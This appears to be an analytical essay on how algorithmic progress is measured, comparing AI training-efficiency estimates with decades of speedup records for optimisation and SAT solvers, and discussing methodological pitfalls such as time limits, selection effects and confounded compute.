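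Newer recurrent networks provide stronger evidence for this. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer et al., 2025) compared transformers with the xLSTM, a redesigned relative of the LSTM, in 672 training runs with up to 7 billion parameters. The xLSTM reached a lower loss than dense transformers for the same FLOPs at every budget tested, over almost five orders of magnitude. This shows that reading text in order isn't what holds a network back at scale, though the xLSTM's internals are too different for the result to show that the LSTMs of 2012 were better than Gundlach and colleagues found. If the xLSTM were the reference algorithm, the transformer's gain would be less than 1.

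### Mixture-of-experts models and reinforcement learning

A mixture-of-experts layer contains many small networks, called experts, and sends each token to a few of them. Gundlach and colleagues assume that this design gives a constant twofold gain, which is probably too low for recent models, and the gain may not be constant. To measure it, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained over 300 models at the Chinese company Ant Group for *Towards Greater Leverage*. The gain was larger when models used a smaller share of their experts and when they were trained with more compute. The fitted constants imply that ten times the compute makes the gain roughly a quarter larger, a much weaker effect than the factor of 2.4 for transformers over LSTMs.

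They predicted a more than sevenfold gain for a model that uses about 3% of its experts for each token and is trained with 10²² FLOPs. To check, they trained a mixture-of-experts model that uses 0.85 billion of its 17.5 billion parameters per token and a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters, each on a trillion tokens. The mixture-of-experts model reached a slightly lower loss with about a seventh of the compute. This supports the predicted size of the gain at one scale, but the evidence that the gain grows with compute comes from the smaller runs, which used up to 3 × 10²⁰ FLOPs.

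Ludziejewski, Krajewski and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*, also found that the gap widens with scale. They estimate a factor of 20 for a run of 10²⁰ FLOPs and more than 40 beyond 10²⁵, whereas the constants of Tian and colleagues would give only about 4 or 5 at 10²⁰. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026), a theoretical analysis, is closer to the view of Gundlach and colleagues. It derives the same exponents as for dense networks when it counts only the parameters in use, and it identifies conditions in which extra experts mainly shift the curve sideways.

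All of these gains are measured in FLOPs, and some of the advantage disappears in practice. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) compares designs on 512 chips. The design that used the smallest fraction of its parameters had the lowest loss for a given number of FLOPs, but it took the most time per FLOP.

Forethought cites studies by Ant Group and by Ludziejewski and colleagues to argue that scale-dependent changes matter even more than Gundlach and colleagues concluded. That seems right for recent models. Replacing the assumed doubling with a gain of 7 would raise the total from 3,360 to nearly 12,000, but that change would be wrong for 2023, because the better recipes mostly came later. If the gain over dense transformers rises by a quarter for every tenfold increase in compute, and compute grows by a factor of 4.2 each year, the gain grows by about 15% a year instead of zero.

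Forethought also suspects that reinforcement learning, which now accounts for much of the improvement in models after pre-training, works better at scale. A model can learn from rewards only if it solves a problem some of the time, and small models often can't. This is plausible, but nobody has measured how the gain changes with compute. Reinforcement learning comes after several other stages of training, so an experiment would have to hold many other choices fixed.

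### Gains that shrink

Sanderson and colleagues tried to sort improvements by whether they depend on compute, using published results and their own tests. They trained models of about 50 million and 110 million parameters for 50,000 steps each:

| Change | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention (shares some calculations to save memory) | 0.67× | 0.93× |
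| Sparse attention (compares each token with only some earlier ones) | 0.52× | 0.96× |
| Layer normalisation | 1.84× | 1.42× |
| Rotary encoding | 1.87× | 1.35× |
| Layer normalisation, rotary encoding and FlashAttention together | 3.48× | 1.80× |

The first two changes made the smaller model less efficient and left the larger one about as efficient as before. Sanderson and colleagues take this as a sign that the changes depend on compute. They classify the other three as compute-independent because they help at both sizes, but the combined gain from those three fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size, so that classification is doubtful. The gain of about 3.5 that Josephson, one of the researchers, reported in a newsletter comes from the smaller model.

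Two model sizes are too few to establish a trend in either direction, and 50,000 steps was less than a tenth of full training. Some of the figures also look wrong. In the larger model, both multi-query and sparse attention finished with a lower loss than the baseline, so their gains should have been above 1 by the paper's definition. The test is therefore weak evidence for the classification. Josephson's suggestion that compute-dependent changes supplied "perhaps ~99%" of the cumulative gain rests mainly on the larger figures from published work.

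Data filtering is a better-documented case of a gain that shrinks as compute grows. Developers usually discard most of the text they collect from the web and train on the best of it. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) compared five filters with no filter, starting from 670 million tokens of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The unfiltered text gave the worst results when compute was low, but the best results when models had 330 million parameters or more and were trained for long enough.

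One reason is repetition. The strictest filter kept about 2% of the text, or 14 million tokens, so a long run had to repeat it many times. *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024) found the same reversal in models that match images with captions, and attributes it to repetition. Repetition can't be the whole explanation, because *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) reports a similar shift in language models that saw each text only once. Keeping the top 3% of the text worked best for small training budgets, and looser filters overtook it as budgets grew. Larger models may be able to learn from text that smaller ones can't learn from.

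These results don't give developers a reason to stop filtering now. Mohri and colleagues estimate that training on all of a 240-trillion-token archive would beat training on a filtered version only at about 10³⁰ FLOPs, about 2,000 times the largest run they cite. They also extrapolated that estimate from archives of at most 10 billion tokens. But filtering is a large part of what developers mean by better data, and a filter that doubles the efficiency of a small test model may help the full-sized model much less.

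## What older software shows about speedups over decades

Measurements of algorithmic progress in AI cover little more than a decade, and applying them to large training runs takes a lot of extrapolation. Other kinds of software have a longer record, and researchers can measure their progress by running an old program and its modern successor on the same problem and the same computer.

The most detailed records come from optimisation software. A linear program is a problem of finding the best value of some quantity, such as the lowest cost of a production plan, within limits on resources such as labour and materials. In a mixed-integer program, some of the answers also have to be whole numbers, such as the number of lorries to send. Companies have sold software for solving both kinds of problem, called solvers, since the 1970s or earlier, and a few old versions still run.

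### The 43,000-fold speedup

In December 2010 a council of scientists that advises the US president published *Designing a Digital Future*, a report on federal computing research. It cited a production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 and took about a minute in 2003, a 43-million-fold speedup. The council credited faster processors with a factor of about 1,000 of that speedup and better algorithms with about 43,000.

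Robert Bixby, who co-founded the companies behind two leading solvers, CPLEX and Gurobi, ran the test behind this claim. As Bixby (2017), in *Computational Progress in Linear and Mixed Integer Programming*, explains, it used a single linear program with 401,640 constraints and about 1.6 million variables. All three versions of CPLEX ran on the same type of computer:

| Version | Year | Running time | Speedup |
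|---|---|---|---|
| CPLEX 1.0 | 1988 | 29.8 days | 1× |
| CPLEX 5.0 | 1997 | 1.5 hours | 480× |
| CPLEX 9.0 | 2003 | 59.1 seconds | 43,500× |

Bixby actually measured the 43,500, which took a month. The 82 years seems to be a calculation, since 29.8 days multiplied by 1,000 to account for slower hardware is 81.6 years.

That result describes only one problem. *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022) reviews Bixby's broader tests of linear programs, in which algorithms accounted for a speedup of about 1,000 times over roughly the same period. From 1997 to 2001, the average speedup across 677 problems was only 2.3 times, though it was over 20 times for those with more than 500,000 rows. Solving the production-planning problem became about 90 times faster between 1997 and 2003.

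The rate didn't last either. A 43,500-fold gain in 15 years means speed doubled every year, and another 17 years at that rate would have brought a further 130,000-fold gain by 2020. But Koch and colleagues found that linear solvers became about nine times faster between 2001 and 2020.

### What an average conceals

In their own tests, Koch and colleagues compared the fastest solver available for each problem around 2001 with the fastest in 2020. Mixed-integer solvers had become about 50 times faster, or 22% a year, against about 12% a year for linear ones. Both rates are far below the 2 to 6 times a year that the *International AI Safety Report* gives for AI. To measure hardware gains separately, the researchers ran the same old code on an old computer and a new one, and it ran about 20 times faster on the new one. Together, hardware and software made linear programs about 180 times faster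 to solve and mixed-integer programs about 1,000 times faster.

The gains on individual problems varied enormously. Koch and colleagues list nine mixed-integer problems that they solved with old software on an old computer and with new software on a new one. The speedups range from 33 to 43,725. (The resemblance to the famous 43,000 is a coincidence.)

Solvers handle the whole-number requirement by splitting a problem into cases, and the largest gains came where new solvers needed far fewer cases. On the most improved problem, the number of cases fell from 28,354 to one, and the time fell from 32 hours to under three seconds. On another problem, the number of cases fell only from about 467,000 to 193,000, and the new solver was 57 times as fast.

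The average speedup for these nine problems depends heavily on how one calculates it:

| Method | All nine problems | Without the most improved one |
|---|---|---|
| Total time, if every problem had taken equally long at first | 118× | 105× |
| Median speedup | 209× | 185× |
| Geometric mean of the speedups | 565× | 328× |
| Total old time divided by total new time | 6,490× | 237× |
| Arithmetic mean of the speedups | 6,840× | 2,230× |

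Solving each problem once would be 6,490 times faster overall, but a single problem took up 97% of the old total time. The geometric mean, which Koch and colleagues use in a slightly adjusted form, gives every problem's speedup equal weight. It is therefore less sensitive to one extreme case and is a reasonable summary of typical progress, but it isn't the speedup that any particular user would see.

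Koch and colleagues did not try to divide the 50-fold gain among individual improvements. One simplification often makes another more effective, and when a developer turns off one feature, others make up for part of the loss. Ablations of language models have the same problem.

### Problems the old program never finished

The 50-fold figure covers only the 105 of 339 mixed-integer problems that both generations of solver could finish within 24 hours. The newest public collection in the study had 149 problems, out of 240, that no old solver could finish in a day, even on a modern computer. The new solvers took an average of 104 seconds on those.

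A ratio needs two running times, and here one is missing. A common solution is to pretend that the old solver finished exactly at the time limit, or to add a penalty by counting each failure as 10 or 100 times the limit. Koch and colleagues show what this does to the speedup on that collection:

| Time limit | Failure counts as the limit | Failure counts as 10 times the limit | Failure counts as 100 times the limit |
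|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 37× | 226× | 1,374× |
| 24 hours | 335× | 1,647× | 8,125× |

The solvers and the problems are the same in every cell, so the experimenter can get almost any speedup by choosing the rule. Koch and colleagues sensibly report instead a 50-fold speedup on problems that both generations of solvers can solve, along with the proportion of problems that only the newer generation can solve.

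One very large linear program shows how much the starting date can matter. When researchers published it in 2008, no solver could handle it. In 2009 one solved it in 139 days, and about a decade later newer software on a bigger computer took 16.5 hours. The speedup is about 200-fold measured from 2009 and infinite measured from 2008. A compute-equivalent gain has the same weakness if the old method could never reach the new one's loss. Hernandez and Brown avoided this in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* by choosing a target accuracy that AlexNet had already reached, although the choice of target can still affect the result.

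Multiplying the gains between successive versions also gets around missing times, but it produces much larger totals. Bixby multiplied the speedups of successive CPLEX versions on a set of 1,852 mixed-integer problems and got a total speedup of 29,530 times for 1991 to 2007. Koch and colleagues cite Andrea Lodi's direct comparison of the first and last of those versions, which gave an average speedup of 67.9 times.

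Part of the explanation is that the 1991 version solved just 15% of the problems within the limit of 30,000 seconds. For most of the rest, the direct comparison had to use the limit in place of the true time, which understates the speedup. The chain probably overstates it. Multiplying successive gains works when every step uses the same problems, but newer versions can finish harder problems, on which gains tend to be larger.

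Suppose version 2 of a program solves an easy problem 10 times faster than version 1, and version 3 solves a hard problem 100 times faster than version 2. Multiplying these speedups gives 1,000. But if version 3 is no faster than version 2 on the easy problem, the total speedup on that problem is only 10. If version 1 could never finish the hard problem, the total speedup on that problem is unknown.

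Bixby extended the chain with a 43-fold gain for Gurobi from 2009 onwards, bringing the total speedup since 1991 to over 1.3 million. Others cite such totals without the method behind them. *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015), a statistics paper, cites an earlier total of 780,000 as the speedup of these solvers. Mittelmann, in *Benchmarking Optimization Software*, puts the historic speedup at a trillion, which presumably includes hardware.

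Hernandez and Brown noted that Bixby, then Gurobi's chief executive, had an incentive to show large gains, but also that time limits made the early solvers look better than they were. The time limits do understate the gain in any single comparison, but the product of many comparisons could still overstate the total gain, because the set of problems that count can change from one step to the next.

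### Which problems get into the test

Koch and colleagues left out problems that were too easy to time accurately and mixed-integer problems that the new solvers could not finish in six hours. Such choices are hard to avoid, but removing more of the easy problems raises the average speedup, and shortening the time limit lowers it.

Collections of test problems have their own biases. People seldom submit problems that a solver finished on the first attempt, so difficult ones are overrepresented. But people also tend to formulate problems in ways that current solvers can handle, which leaves out some of the hardest. Developers also tune new solvers on the public collections, which probably makes progress look faster than it is on other problems.

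Speedups can be much larger on harder problems. In a comparison of CPLEX versions from 1997 and 2002, the average speedup on mixed-integer problems was about 12-fold, but it was 528-fold on those that had taken the old version more than 27 hours. Some of that difference may be due to chance. Reordering a problem's rows and columns can greatly change a solver's running time, so problems chosen because the old solver was slow on them will include some on which it was slow by chance. A new solver would look faster on those even if it were no faster in general.

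*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) found a milder version of the same pattern in Boolean satisfiability (SAT). Solving a SAT problem means determining whether any combination of true and false values makes a logical formula true. Grace used results from competitions in 2007, 2009 and 2011, and compared the best times on 189 problems that appeared in two consecutive competitions. The average problem took 35% less time after two years, or 19% less a year. The reduction was 9% a year for problems that had taken under a second and 24% for those that had taken over 100 seconds.

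Grace's average is in the first row of the table for the nine problems. It treats the problems as equal shares of one job, so Amdahl's law limits how much a few very large speedups can raise it.

The competition results are modest compared with the speedups on a list that the SAT researcher João Marques-Silva compiled to illustrate rapid progress. One problem on that list took 1,805 seconds in 1994 and 0.01 seconds in 2001, a speedup of about 180,000 times, although it's unclear whether the hardware also changed. Grace trusts competitions more than retrospective lists, because their organisers choose the problems before anyone knows how much progress there will be.

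### Six domains and 113 families

Fields can be as unrepresentative as problems, since those with rapid progress attract attention. Grace looked at six:

| Domain | Progress | Contribution of software |
|---|---|---|
| SAT | 12–29% less time a year on competition problems | Nearly all, as hardware changed little |
| Chess and Go | About 50 rating points a year in chess, one handicap stone a year in Go | Roughly half |
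| Factoring large numbers | Record grew by about 5.5 digits a year | Unclear |
| Physics simulations | Exponential growth in effective speed | Roughly half |
| Operations research | Some mixed-integer solvers doubled in speed each year | All, on fixed hardware |
| Machine learning | Shrinking gains in percentage accuracy | Not separated |

The SAT range comes from Grace's detailed results, and the paper's summary gives a lower range, 5 to 15%. Overall, Grace concluded that algorithms had contributed 50 to 100% as much as hardware. This is a rough judgement, because nobody can average rating points, digits and seconds. The factoring record is especially hard to interpret because the computing time used for each record grew about 10,000-fold from 1990. Grace also warns that the physics figures come from a report that argued for more funding, and that the solver figures drew attention because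 progress was fast.

Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, set out to avoid hand-picked examples. They went through 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers and identified 113 "families", each containing the algorithms for one problem, such as sorting a list. They did not run any programs. For each family, they worked out how the number of steps in the worst case grows with the size of the input, n, and how far later discoveries reduced it. They compared 110 of the families with the growth in processor speed:

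| Input size | Families that improved faster than hardware | Median improvement per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 18% | 6% |
| 1 million | 30% | 15% |
| 1 billion | 43% | 28% |

The rates rise with n because a better order of growth saves more on larger inputs, as with Facebook's mutual-friends calculation. *How quickly do algorithms improve?* (Gordon, 2021), MIT's announcement of the study, gives the 43% as the result for "large computing problems" without adding that "large" means a billion items.

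Progress was also uneven across families. Just under half barely improved at any size, in some cases perhaps because the best known algorithm was already optimal, while 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year. In this 14%, the number of steps originally grew exponentially with n, until someone found a method whose steps grow only as a power of n. These enormous speedups are therefore often measured against programs that nobody could have run to completion, even for 100 items.

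These gains usually came as a few large jumps, so an annual rate describes them poorly. The average family had only 1.44 improvements after its first algorithm. Researchers improved 34% of the known families in the 1970s and a smaller share in later decades.

Counting worst-case steps lets researchers compare many fields, but it leaves out much of what users notice. Sherry and Thompson ignore constant factors, so making a program 100 times faster by removing waste would not count. Most of the 50-fold gain in mixed-integer solvers probably wouldn't count either, because it came from tricks that help with typical problems but leave the worst case exponential. Still, the study shows that solvers are a poor guide to algorithms in general, and that a typical algorithm family improved more slowly than hardware except on extremely large inputs.

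### Old solvers on new computers

Bixby asked whether 2017 software on a 1991 computer would solve a mixed-integer problem faster than 1991 software on a 2017 computer. He estimated that it would, by a factor of about 300, but that estimate appears to rely on the chained total of 1.3 million. The gap is much smaller in the figures from Koch and colleagues. From 2001 to 2020, software sped up the solving of mixed-integer problems by a factor of 50 and hardware by a factor of 20, so new software on an old computer would be 2.5 times as fast as old software on a new one. For linear programs, old software on a new computer would be faster, by a factor of slightly more than two.

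Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, ran this kind of contest. They gave three solvers from 1996 to 2003 a computer from 2019, and three from 2016 to 2019 a computer from 1999. Each solver had 900 seconds for each of 200 problems. The new solvers on the old computer solved 77, 98 and 106 problems, and the old solvers on the new computer solved 71, 76 and 93. Counting every problem that at least one solver in a group could finish gives a tie:

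| | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Old solvers | 87 | 124 |
| New solvers | 124 | 198 |

The researchers conclude that algorithms mattered at least as much as hardware. That is fair for this test, but they had to choose problems that suited both the modern solvers and the 1999 computer. They rejected one older collection because a modern solver finished almost every problem in under a second. They also rejected more recent competition problems because some were too large for the 1999 computer. Those larger problems might have favoured the new solvers if the old computer could have held them.

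New hardware alone and new software alone each added 37 solved problems, but together they added 111. This could happen even if neither made the other more effective. If each makes solving 20 times faster, a problem that was originally 300 times too slow needs both. Some evidence suggests that the two did interact, however. The winner of a 2019 competition solved the most problems of all six solvers on the new computer, but the fewest of the three new solvers on the old one. Fichte and colleagues suspect that its developers had tuned it for modern hardware.

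Running old and new programs on the same machine can't fully separate hardware gains from software gains, because old code can't use instructions and extra processor cores that didn't exist when it was written. A test on a new computer therefore counts some of the benefit of new hardware as better software. Faster hardware may also help researchers find better algorithms. Overcoming Bias' *Why does hardware grow like algorithms* suggests that decent ideas are always plentiful but that many are hard to explore until computers become fast enough. If so, some of the software gains in these tests would not have happened without decades of faster hardware, even though the same-machine comparison counts them all as software gains.

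## How total progress is estimated from finished models

Researchers can run a 1990s solver on a modern computer, but hardly anyone can afford to train an old AI design at the scale of today's largest runs. Most estimates of total progress therefore rely on models that developers have already trained. Researchers can get a rate of progress from these models either by tracking how the least compute needed to reach a given level of performance changes over time, or by fitting an equation to all the models together.

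### The cheapest model at a fixed level

The simpler procedure has three steps:

1. Choose a level of performance that some early model reached.
2. For each later date, find the model that reached that level with the least training compute.
3. Plot those amounts of compute on a logarithmic scale against time and draw a line through them. The slope gives the rate of progress.

Hernandez and Brown retrained 15 popular designs and measured the compute each one needed to match AlexNet's performance. The compute required fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, which amounts to a halving every 16 months.

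The answer depends heavily on the level. In an appendix to *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu tried five levels of accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The last column converts their halving times:

| Accuracy required | Halving time (months) | Improvement per year |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 7.72 | 2.9× |
| 70% | 7.46 | 3.0× |
| 80% | 6.71 | 3.5× |
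| 84% | 5.35 | 4.7× |
| 88% | 0.67 | about 250,000× |

An old design can reach an easy target with a modest amount of extra compute, so later inventions save little compute. It might need an enormous amount to reach a hard target, in which case better methods account for nearly all of the estimated progress.

A shortage of models makes the problem worse. Ho and colleagues applied the procedure to language models in 2024 and found a halving time of 5.9 months for models about as good as GPT-2, but 14.9 months for models about as good as Megatron-LM. These two performance levels are almost the same, and their ranges of loss overlap, so the difference in halving times must come largely from which few models happened to fall in each range. Ho and colleagues decided not to rely on this method for their main result.

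Results from recent models can be absurd. Epoch AI noted in its newsletter that GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used around a fifth of the training compute. A line through those two points implies that efficiency improves by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, each year.

### An equation for many models

Ho and colleagues' main estimate uses every model they could. They gathered over 400 language models and kept the 231 that came with a loss on one of three standard collections of text, a publication date, a parameter count and the amount of training data. They then took the scaling law for model size and data and let both quantities become more effective with time:

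L = A/(N × e^(at))^α + B/(D × e^(bt))^β

Here t is the number of years since a reference date, and a and b are yearly rates of progress. If a is 0.1, a new model performs as well as a model from the year before that is about 10% larger.

The fitted values are about 0.06 for a and 0.90 for b. Compute is proportional to N × D, so the two rates add to 0.96 a year for effective compute, giving a halving time of ln 2 / 0.96 years, or 8.7 months. The published figure, a median over many fits to resampled data, is 8.4 months, with a 95% interval from 4.5 to 14.3. A halving time of 8.4 months is an improvement of about 2.7 times a year, which most people round to 3.

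The equation is one of about 90 that the researchers compared by checking how well each predicted the performance of models left out of the fit. Pooling the ten best gives a similar median, 7.8 months, but a much wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months. The interval around the 8.4-month estimate understates the uncertainty because it is calculated as if the form of the equation were known.

The well-known estimate of a 22,000-fold gain comes from extending this rate over many years. Gundlach and colleagues give it for 2012 to 2023, but the original paper gives it for 2014 to 2023. A halving every 8.4 months compounds to about 7,400-fold over nine years and 20,000-fold over ten, so the total depends heavily on whether the period is counted as nine years or ten. Ho and colleagues did not observe a gain of even 10,000-fold anywhere in their data, and they warn that the extrapolation ignores how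 gains depend on scale.

Erdil and Besiroglu had used the same approach on image classifiers in 2022. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved every nine months, with an interval of 4 to 25 months. Hernandez and Brown had estimated 16 months, a difference that Erdil and Besiroglu attributed partly to AlexNet being an easy target. Some of their compute figures are rough because they often assumed 30% utilisation when a paper gave only the chips and the training time. If a run achieved 45%, it used 1.5 times as much compute as they recorded, and the method looks 1.5 times as efficient as it was.

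### The estimates of 2025 and 2026

Most benchmarks become too easy within a year or two, which makes it hard to compare models over a long period. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by placing 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. Each model has a capability and each benchmark a difficulty, and the expected score depends on the difference between them. Researchers can then compare two models through the benchmarks that link them, even if no one tested both on the same one.

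The next step relates capability to training compute F:

capability = k × ln F + b

Here b stands for the quality of the methods and data. The researchers estimated k within each of three generations of Meta's Llama models, because models of one generation share methods and data and differ mainly in scale. The average value of k was 0.168. Among the most capable models of each period, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

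That figure depends on k, which was estimated from just 12 models. The first two generations of Llama imply rates of 5× and 4× per year, while Llama 3.1 implies 20×. The less compute helps, the more methods must have improved to explain the same rise in capability. The researchers distrust the Llama 3.1 result but found no good reason to exclude it, so their range runs from 1× to 50× per year.

Aaron Scher's post for MIRI again looked for the models that reached each capability level with the least training compute, using models from 2023 to 2025 and a combined index of benchmark scores. Each level of the index gives its own estimate of how fast the required compute falls. The median estimate is 16-fold a year, and an average using weights Scher chose by judgement is about 60-fold. Three middling levels give estimates from about 17-fold to 26-fold a year, but one higher level gives 30,000-fold,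 so the average depends a lot on how much weight the extreme levels get. Scher predicted 20-fold for the following year, which is near the low end of these estimates.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) used METR's time horizon, the human working time needed for tasks that a model completes 50% of the time. Tadepalli reports their estimate of the contribution from algorithms as a factor of 3.6 a year (1.27 in natural logarithms), with a 95% interval from about 2 to 37.

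These estimates all describe an average or a frontier, not how much developers differ. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) fitted an equation to the scores of 809 models, released between October 2022 and March 2025, on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. The equation includes a separate efficiency level for each of three periods and each large developer. Ten times the compute multiplied the odds of a right answer by about 2.2. Between the first period and the last, the odds at the same compute roughly doubled, the same gain as from using 7.5 times as much compute. The midpoints of those periods are about 1.6 years apart, so progress shared across developers multiplied efficiency by roughly 3.5 per year.

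The differences between developers were larger than that. To reach the same score, small developers' models needed 61 times as much compute as Microsoft's, but only 2.3 times as much as DeepSeek's. Even after allowing for the developer and the period, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency were, by the equation's estimate, 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th.

*The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 per year. It then restricts the comparison to open models, to limit the effect of competition on prices, and divides out the fall in hardware costs, which leaves algorithmic progress of about 3 times a year. This estimate is based on the cost of running a finished model, so it agrees with the training estimates only if running and training become more efficient at the same pace.

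| Estimate | Period | Metric | Improvement per year | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown (2020) | 2012–2019 | AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet | 1.7× | – |
| Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) | from 2012 | Accuracy on ImageNet | 2.5× | 1.4–10× |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | 2012–2023 | Loss on standard texts | 2.7× | 1.8–6.3× |
| MIRI (2025) | 2023–2025 | Index of benchmarks | 16× or 60× | 2–200× (80%, for a forecast of 20×) |
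| Ho and colleagues (2025) | up to 2025 | 38 benchmarks on one scale | 6× | 1–50× (range across Llama families) |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) | up to 2025 | Length of task completed | 3.6× | 2–37× |
| Mertens and colleagues (2026) | 2022–2025 | MMLU-Pro | about 3.5× | – |
| *The Price of Progress* (2025) | 2024–2025 | Running cost for a fixed score on science questions | 3.2× | 1.5–6.8× (90%) |

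Several of these figures are close to 3. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes mocks the idea that such agreement is reassuring. He compares Ho and colleagues' 2024 rate with the price estimate and Amodei's guess of 4, and argues that they describe three different things and agree by coincidence. He seems right about the price estimate. The estimates based on training compute have more in common, but they also share weaknesses, so they shouldn't count as independent confirmations.

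Anson Ho, who worked on two of the studies in the table, now guesses that algorithmic progress across all training, including post-training, is about 10 times a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. In Epoch AI's newsletter, he calls the evidence "pretty shoddy" and says his guess might change from day to day.

### Benchmarks and lucky winners

The estimated rate of progress depends on the test used. When Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis on hard mathematics problems, shared progress rose from 7.5-fold to 11-fold, and the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles grew from 41-fold to 186-fold. Faster progress in mathematics is expected because developers have worked hard on it. The rate for a popular benchmark is therefore a poor guide to progress in skills that nobody was trying to improve.

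Some of the apparent progress may not be real. A reader of MIRI's post thought its estimated rate of progress was too high because newer models are more likely to have been trained towards the benchmarks or to have seen the questions. The reader also mentioned training in step-by-step reasoning, but that is a weaker objection because such training is a real improvement in method. It counts against the estimate only if the estimate is meant to measure pre-training alone.

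Tracking the model that needs the least compute has another problem, because it selects for exceptional developers and models. Mertens and colleagues looked for the smallest training run that reached 15% on MMLU-Pro, after adjusting for guessing. Among major developers, the compute required fell 50-fold. Including small developers made the fall nearly 8,000-fold over the same period. Shared progress was 7.5-fold. On a logarithmic scale, that is about half of the 50-fold fall but less than a quarter of the 8,000-fold one, so most of the larger fall came from the particular developers and models that happened to need the least compute.

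When more models are released, the most efficient one can be better than before without any progress in methods. Suppose efficiency follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with the 41-fold spread that Mertens and colleagues found. The best of 100 models will then typically be about four times as efficient as the best of ten. If ten developers released a model one year and 100 did so the next, all using the same mix of methods, a researcher who tracked the most efficient model could report a fourfold improvement.

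### Separating compute from time

Fitting an equation to all the models avoids having to select the best ones, but the equation has to separate the effects of more compute and better methods, which have grown together. Suppose scores rise by 10 points a year while every developer uses exactly ten times as much compute as the year before. The results would fit perfectly whether the extra compute supplied all 10 points and methods hadn't improved, or it supplied only 5 and a tenfold improvement in methods supplied the rest.

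Ho and colleagues acknowledge that compute and new methods have usually arrived together, which makes their contributions hard to separate. Only differences in compute among models of the same age can separate them. But developers choose how much compute to use, and their choices may depend on how good their methods are.

Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, shows what can go wrong. The 2024 equation treats efficiency as a function of the date alone, as though every developer had equally good methods in any given year. Suppose instead that Lab A has better methods than Lab B and gets by with less compute. In the example below, ten times the effective compute is always worth 10 points, and both labs' methods improve by a factor of 3.2 between the two dates:

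| Model | Compute | Efficiency | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab A, earlier | 1 | 3.2 | 5 |
| Lab B, earlier | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Lab A, later | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Lab B, later | 100 | 3.2 | 25 |

A researcher who sees only compute, date and score will infer that ten times the compute adds 5 points, because that is the gap between the two labs at each date. Each lab's score then rises by 15 points while its compute grows tenfold, so the researcher attributes the other 10 points to better methods. At 5 points for every factor of ten, that is a 100-fold improvement. The researcher's equation fits all four models exactly, but the true improvement is 3.2-fold.

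The error reverses if Lab A, the better lab, also has the larger budgets. The scores then become 15 and 0 at the earlier date, and 30 and 15 at the later one. Ten times the compute appears to add 15 points. That accounts for the whole rise, so methods seem not to have improved at all.

Whitfill proves that, under mild conditions, the estimate is too high if developers with better methods use less data or compute, and too low if they use more. Either is plausible, since a company with good engineers may also have large datasets, but a company that can win with a small training run has less reason to pay for a big one. In simulations using the dataset sizes and dates from the 2024 study, true progress of 45% a year was estimated as 93% when the correlation was −0.5, and as 16.5% when it was +0.5. The exact size of these errors depends on how much Whitfill assumed developers differ.

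Some evidence suggests that the 2024 rate is too high. Experiments that hold the method fixed put β, the exponent on data, at about 0.37, while the fit to finished models gives 0.04. The rate b is a yearly effect divided by β, so using the experimental value would cut b about ninefold, from 0.90 to 0.10. The yearly improvement would fall from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 1.1. Ho has called this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

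The ninefold correction is probably too large, because the two exponents come from different formulas. The formula fitted to the experiments includes a term for irreducible loss, and the main 2024 equation doesn't. Scaling laws without that term usually have exponents of around 0.05. However, Ho and colleagues got similar exponents when they added the term, so the formulas can't fully explain the difference. They suspect that their models cover too narrow a range of compute to tell the competing exponents apart. Whitfill offers the factor of nine only as a first pass and notes that the studies could differ for many other reasons.

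Later studies partly address the problem. Mertens and colleagues give each large developer its own efficiency, which accounts for lasting differences between companies but not for the large differences between one company's own models. Those differences may also be related to how much compute the company gave each model. Estimating k within a Llama generation comes closer to an experiment, but it relies on a dozen models from one company. Whitfill prefers to run actual experiments, in which researchers assign the compute or the method themselves. People who retrain GPT-2 with newer methods do this on a small scale.

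### Data or algorithms

Even a perfect estimate of the progress that compute doesn't explain wouldn't identify its cause. Beren Millidge (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that most of it comes from better data. Developers once trained models on barely filtered web pages, but now they use heavily processed text, much of it written by other models and aimed at the tasks developers care about. Companies also seem to think data matters, since Surge AI, which sells training data, had revenue of over $1 billion.

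Architectures have changed less. Epoch AI's newsletter compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years later. If efficiency had improved 10 times a year, the newer model would be about a million times as efficient, but the two designs don't look different enough to account for that. Spending on data and visible differences in design are indirect evidence, because a company may pay a great deal for data that helps only a little, and a small design change can matter a lot in a large run.

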